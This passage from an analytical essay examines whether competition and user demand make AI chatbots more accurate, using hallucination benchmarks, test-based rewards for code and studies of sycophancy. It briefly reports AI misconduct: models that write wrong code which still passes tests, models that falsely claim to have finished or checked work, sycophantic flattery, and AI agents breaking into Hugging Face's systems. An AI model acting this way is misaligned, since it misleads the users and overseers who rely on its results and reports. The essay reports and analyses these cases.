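Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests the gains in sales weren't just a quirk of the simulation. It doesn't show that the false claims won people over, since very few pitches contained any. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which their simulated audiences had little opportunity to do.

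### Which assumptions matter most

The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what users can find out. In both papers by Collina and her co-authors, users know how well each chatbot would serve them. In El and Zou's experiment, the audience sees only the messages, and a false claim has no later consequences. In Zheng and colleagues' model, which lies between these extremes, competition helps some users and harms others.

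Not every customer has to check. Suppose that an invented detail wins 56% of the customers who can't check it but only 20% of those who do. Its overall share falls to half once one customer in six checks:

$$0.56 \times \tfrac56 + 0.20 \times \tfrac16 = 0.50$$

If enough people check, a firm that lies loses customers, which also protects people who never check. But this works only if everyone sees the same message. A chatbot that can predict which users are likely to check could give them accurate answers and give everyone else careless ones.

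The other assumption is that companies' interests differ. Competition is more likely to expose one company's bias towards its own products than a habit they all profit from, such as keeping users talking. Even if users can judge accuracy and companies' interests differ, Spence's argument applies when most users are too settled to leave. Competition is therefore most likely to improve accuracy on tasks such as programming, where users often discover errors quickly and businesses can test several models before they buy. It is least likely to help someone who asks a private question on a free account and has no way to check the answer.

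## Where demand for accuracy does get through

On most published tests, chatbots released in 2026 make far fewer factual errors than the ones they replaced. Some of that improvement would have happened whatever users wanted, but some of it probably happened because users wanted accuracy.

### Falling error rates

The table combines results of OpenAI's tests for factual errors, as reported in AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, AI Directory and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

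| New model | Compared with | Questions | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Similar to ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Up from 1.1% to 1.5% of claims |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Similar to ordinary ChatGPT conversations | Down from 1.5% to 0.8% of claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | Down 52.5% |
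| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Down 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Both of the above, plus other fact-heavy questions | Down about 60% |

Progress wasn't steady, since GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor. But if the medical, legal and financial questions stayed comparable, GPT-5.6 Sol would make about 19 errors for every 100 that GPT-5.3 Instant made ($100 \times 0.475 \times 0.4$).

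OpenAI ran these tests itself, but outside testers have also found large improvements. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, has a scale from −100 to 100. At its launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy.

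Models still make many errors on harder tasks. For *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, had another model ask follow-up questions, and told the chatbots to cite their sources. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 30% of the time with web search and 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which had a 0.8% error rate on OpenAI's test, hallucinated 38.2% of the time on this one even with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

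The two figures measure different things. *HALLUHARD* counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. This strict standard is right for people who trust citations without opening them. The AI judge also made some mistakes, agreeing with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

### Demand or general progress?

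A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more, or by declining more often when it doesn't know. If $A$ is the share of questions it answers correctly and $H$ is its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, the share it gets wrong is

$$(1-A)\,H$$

General progress mostly raises $A$. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate of 88%. It made fewer errors only because there were fewer questions it couldn't answer correctly.

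GPT-6 Astra improved in the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If both models answered 60% of questions correctly, the share of wrong answers would fall from 37% to 20%. A model with a 92% rate would have to answer 78% of questions correctly to give as few wrong answers. Such a large change in how often a model declines to answer is unlikely to be a by-product of general progress, so OpenAI probably trained for it.

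A low hallucination rate by itself proves little. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, the lowest rate was 1%. The model with that rate was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that knew little but hardly ever attempted a question it couldn't answer.

It is harder to establish why OpenAI wanted Astra to guess less. Users' complaints are one plausible reason, since OpenAI turns conversations that users flag into tests. Competition is another. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 Thinking as making 38% fewer factual errors than its predecessor, and its head of applications said that Altman's "code red" had brought in extra resources to finish the model, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2, Touting Fewer Hallucinations in 'Thinking' Variant*. OpenAI may also have wanted to rank higher in the Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience. Under any of these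 explanations, somebody at OpenAI expected accuracy to matter to customers or their advisers.

Buyers still have trouble verifying what companies advertise. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours. That change raised the apparent improvement from 66% to 79%, and OpenAI later revised the figures again. The company said its corrections gave its best estimate of the models' performance, but customers had no way to tell which figures were more accurate.

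### Work that can be checked

Running code often exposes mistakes in it. Fan and colleagues give the example of `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible function name that does not exist in the pandas library, so a program that calls it stops with an error message. A false account of a court decision produces no error message, so somebody has to look up the case to find the mistake.

The same test that exposes an error to the user can also train the model. Suppose that a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Correct programs always pass, and wrong ones slip through with probability $m$. The correct program's average lead in reward is

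$$1 - m$$

This is positive as long as the tests catch some wrong programs, because polish does not affect test results. Polish does affect raters' judgments. In the earlier example of a plain, accurate answer and a polished, false one, the accurate answer fell behind when fewer than 27% of raters noticed the error.

If raters notice 20% of errors, training with $\beta = 5$ raises the share of false answers from 30% to 49%. If tests catch only 20% of wrong programs, training under the same formula lowers the share of wrong programs from 30% to 14%. How engineers scale the rewards affects the size of these changes but not their direction.

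A model can learn to write wrong programs that pass tests, as Wen and colleagues' models did. Right-or-wrong rewards can also encourage guessing, as benchmarks do. Fan and colleagues cite research which found that training with such rewards can make models less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

Even in programming, users can check the code more easily than they can check the chatbot's description of its work. OpenAI tests whether its models falsely claim to have completed an action or verified a result. On tasks chosen to provoke this, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. A user who reads that all the tests have passed and doesn't rerun them is like a reader who trusts a citation without opening it.

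Experts can make some open-ended questions checkable too, though it takes work. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health, which patients couldn't have done themselves. On HealthBench Professional, a related test for clinicians, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 32.9, GPT-5.5 Instant 38.4 and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 54.0. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a model can't raise its score simply by writing more.

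That approach doesn't extend to someone who asks whether to forgive a sister, because no later event would show that the advice was correct.

### Businesses that test before they buy

A business can measure accuracy in a way that few consumers can. Suppose a company has 2,000 old invoices with known correct entries and runs two models on them. One gets 2% wrong and the other 4%, or about 40 and 80 mistakes. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11, so the company can be confident that the first model is more accurate. The A/B test in the earlier example missed a similar difference with 100,000 people in each group, because it counted return visits instead of mistakes.

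If the company processes 100,000 invoices a year and each mistake costs $20 to fix, choosing the better model also saves it $40,000 a year. The company can repeat the trial whenever a supplier releases a new model. Between trials, its staff can report the errors they find to whoever renews the contract, whereas a consumer knows only about their own bad answers. The contract itself may add little protection, since OpenAI's business terms make the customer responsible for checking accuracy.

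Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial of this kind at the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. A buyer relying on that index would have known which models were strongest but not whether any was good enough for this work.

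Public benchmarks are also starting to reflect professional customers' requirements. Artificial Analysis runs a test of 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. In the latest version, developed with Harvey, a document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. On a coding test from Cognition, a model succeeds only if a project's maintainers would accept its changes. Both rules resemble the way a demanding employer judges work.

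There is less evidence that accuracy decides which supplier a business picks. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company* that Anthropic had become a favourite with businesses, especially software engineers, because of its popular coding tools and its reputation for safety. This fits the theory that demand for accuracy has the most effect where work can be checked. But coding tools can be popular for their speed or design, and a reputation for safety isn't the same as a low error rate. Lightcap mentioned tools that integrate deeply with a company's systems as something OpenAI's own range lacked. A business may sensibly choose a slightly less accurate model that already works with its software.

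Consumers benefit from these buyers only if the improvements carry over to the models they use. Often they should, because training a model to be more careful with contracts will probably make it more careful in general. But a supplier can also maintain separate versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work and of its coding product, Codex, stayed on the July version. Separate versions make it possible to give demanding customers accuracy that others don't get.

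### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A company loses money when customers leave, but it doesn't learn from their exit what went wrong. It can learn that from complaints, but it may ignore them if the customers have nowhere else to go.

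For rare errors, complaints can be far more informative than departures. In the A/B test example, 1,000 people discovered a serious error within the week, but too few of them left for the company to notice. If only one in 20 reported it, the company would have 50 conversations to examine, and an engineer could confirm each mistake without needing a majority of users to agree.

What a company learns from user reports depends on who sends them. People who know a subject well will flag more errors about it than beginners, although beginners need more protection. A large business customer can raise a problem with its supplier directly, while a free user's report is one among millions. Public outcry can also get through, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but people with time and an audience are better placed to generate it.

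Hirschman also warned that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, which deprives a company of its best critics. Chatbot users can instead fix the problem themselves, which may have the same effect.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers collected them by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy in discussions from the second half of 2025.

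Some users recognised flattery by its stock phrases, such as praise for an ordinary question. Others tested for it. One proposed bad startup ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Users also asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or asked it twice with different wording to see whether the answer changed with their apparent opinion.

Their remedies varied just as much:

- Many wrote standing instructions, for example telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning.
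- Some hid their own view. One user advised against asking whether a banana had caused an allergic reaction, and suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead.
- Some skipped the compliments and read only the rest.
- Others changed chatbots or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The person with the startup moved to Grok and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude, which shows that it would disagree but not that it was accurate.

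These workarounds help the people who use them but hide the problem from the company. Users who have learned to ignore flattery keep coming back, so they appear satisfied when the company measures return rates. They are also among the people best able to describe what is wrong, but they no longer have much reason to. A company could recover some of this information by counting how many users write instructions asking for criticism, which are demands stated in advance and in the product itself.

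OpenAI could not have drawn a clear message from the forum, though. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% was positive. These estimates are rough because the researchers counted emotional words from a list. People who post about sycophancy also aren't typical users. Some of the praise was for emotional support. A mental health practitioner admired GPT-4o for telling people that seeking help had taken courage, which a chatbot can do without endorsing anything false.

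### Rules that companies set for themselves

Companies can also decide to make a model accurate without any signal from the market. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and trains them on worked examples of the spec's principles. Anthropic has a similar document called a constitution. Rules like these may help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy, although users' limited taste for flattery could also explain it.

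A written rule does little until somebody measures whether the model follows it. OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy didn't stop the April 2025 update.

A failed test doesn't always stop a release, either. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* describes the company's published tests, including those for hallucination, as one part of its decision-making. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI alone decided to release it anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad answers. That may have been the right decision, and the company promised to investigate the discrepancy.

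OpenAI has since added stricter checks that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. These test for dangerous behaviour, not ordinary factual errors. OpenAI introduced them without customers having to ask, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Rules about accuracy either express users' demand or replace it, depending on whether demand is judged by what users say or by what they do. Users rarely notice errors in answers to the difficult medical, legal and financial questions that OpenAI uses as a test, so their clicks gave the company little reason to improve those answers. Yet GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models that OpenAI introduced in August, cut errors on these questions by over 60%, and by only about 30% on the other two sets. A company that followed its users' reactions would probably have reduced errors more on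 the other two sets. OpenAI set aside what users' behaviour seemed to show and gave them the accuracy they say they want.

Reducing sycophancy is a harder case because some users object to the result. When OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable, it relied on its own judgment of what was good for users as much as on their requests. User protests then led it to restore GPT-4o for subscribers. OpenAI had set the rule itself and was free to relax it, whereas a supplier that starts failing a customer's invoice test can lose the contract.
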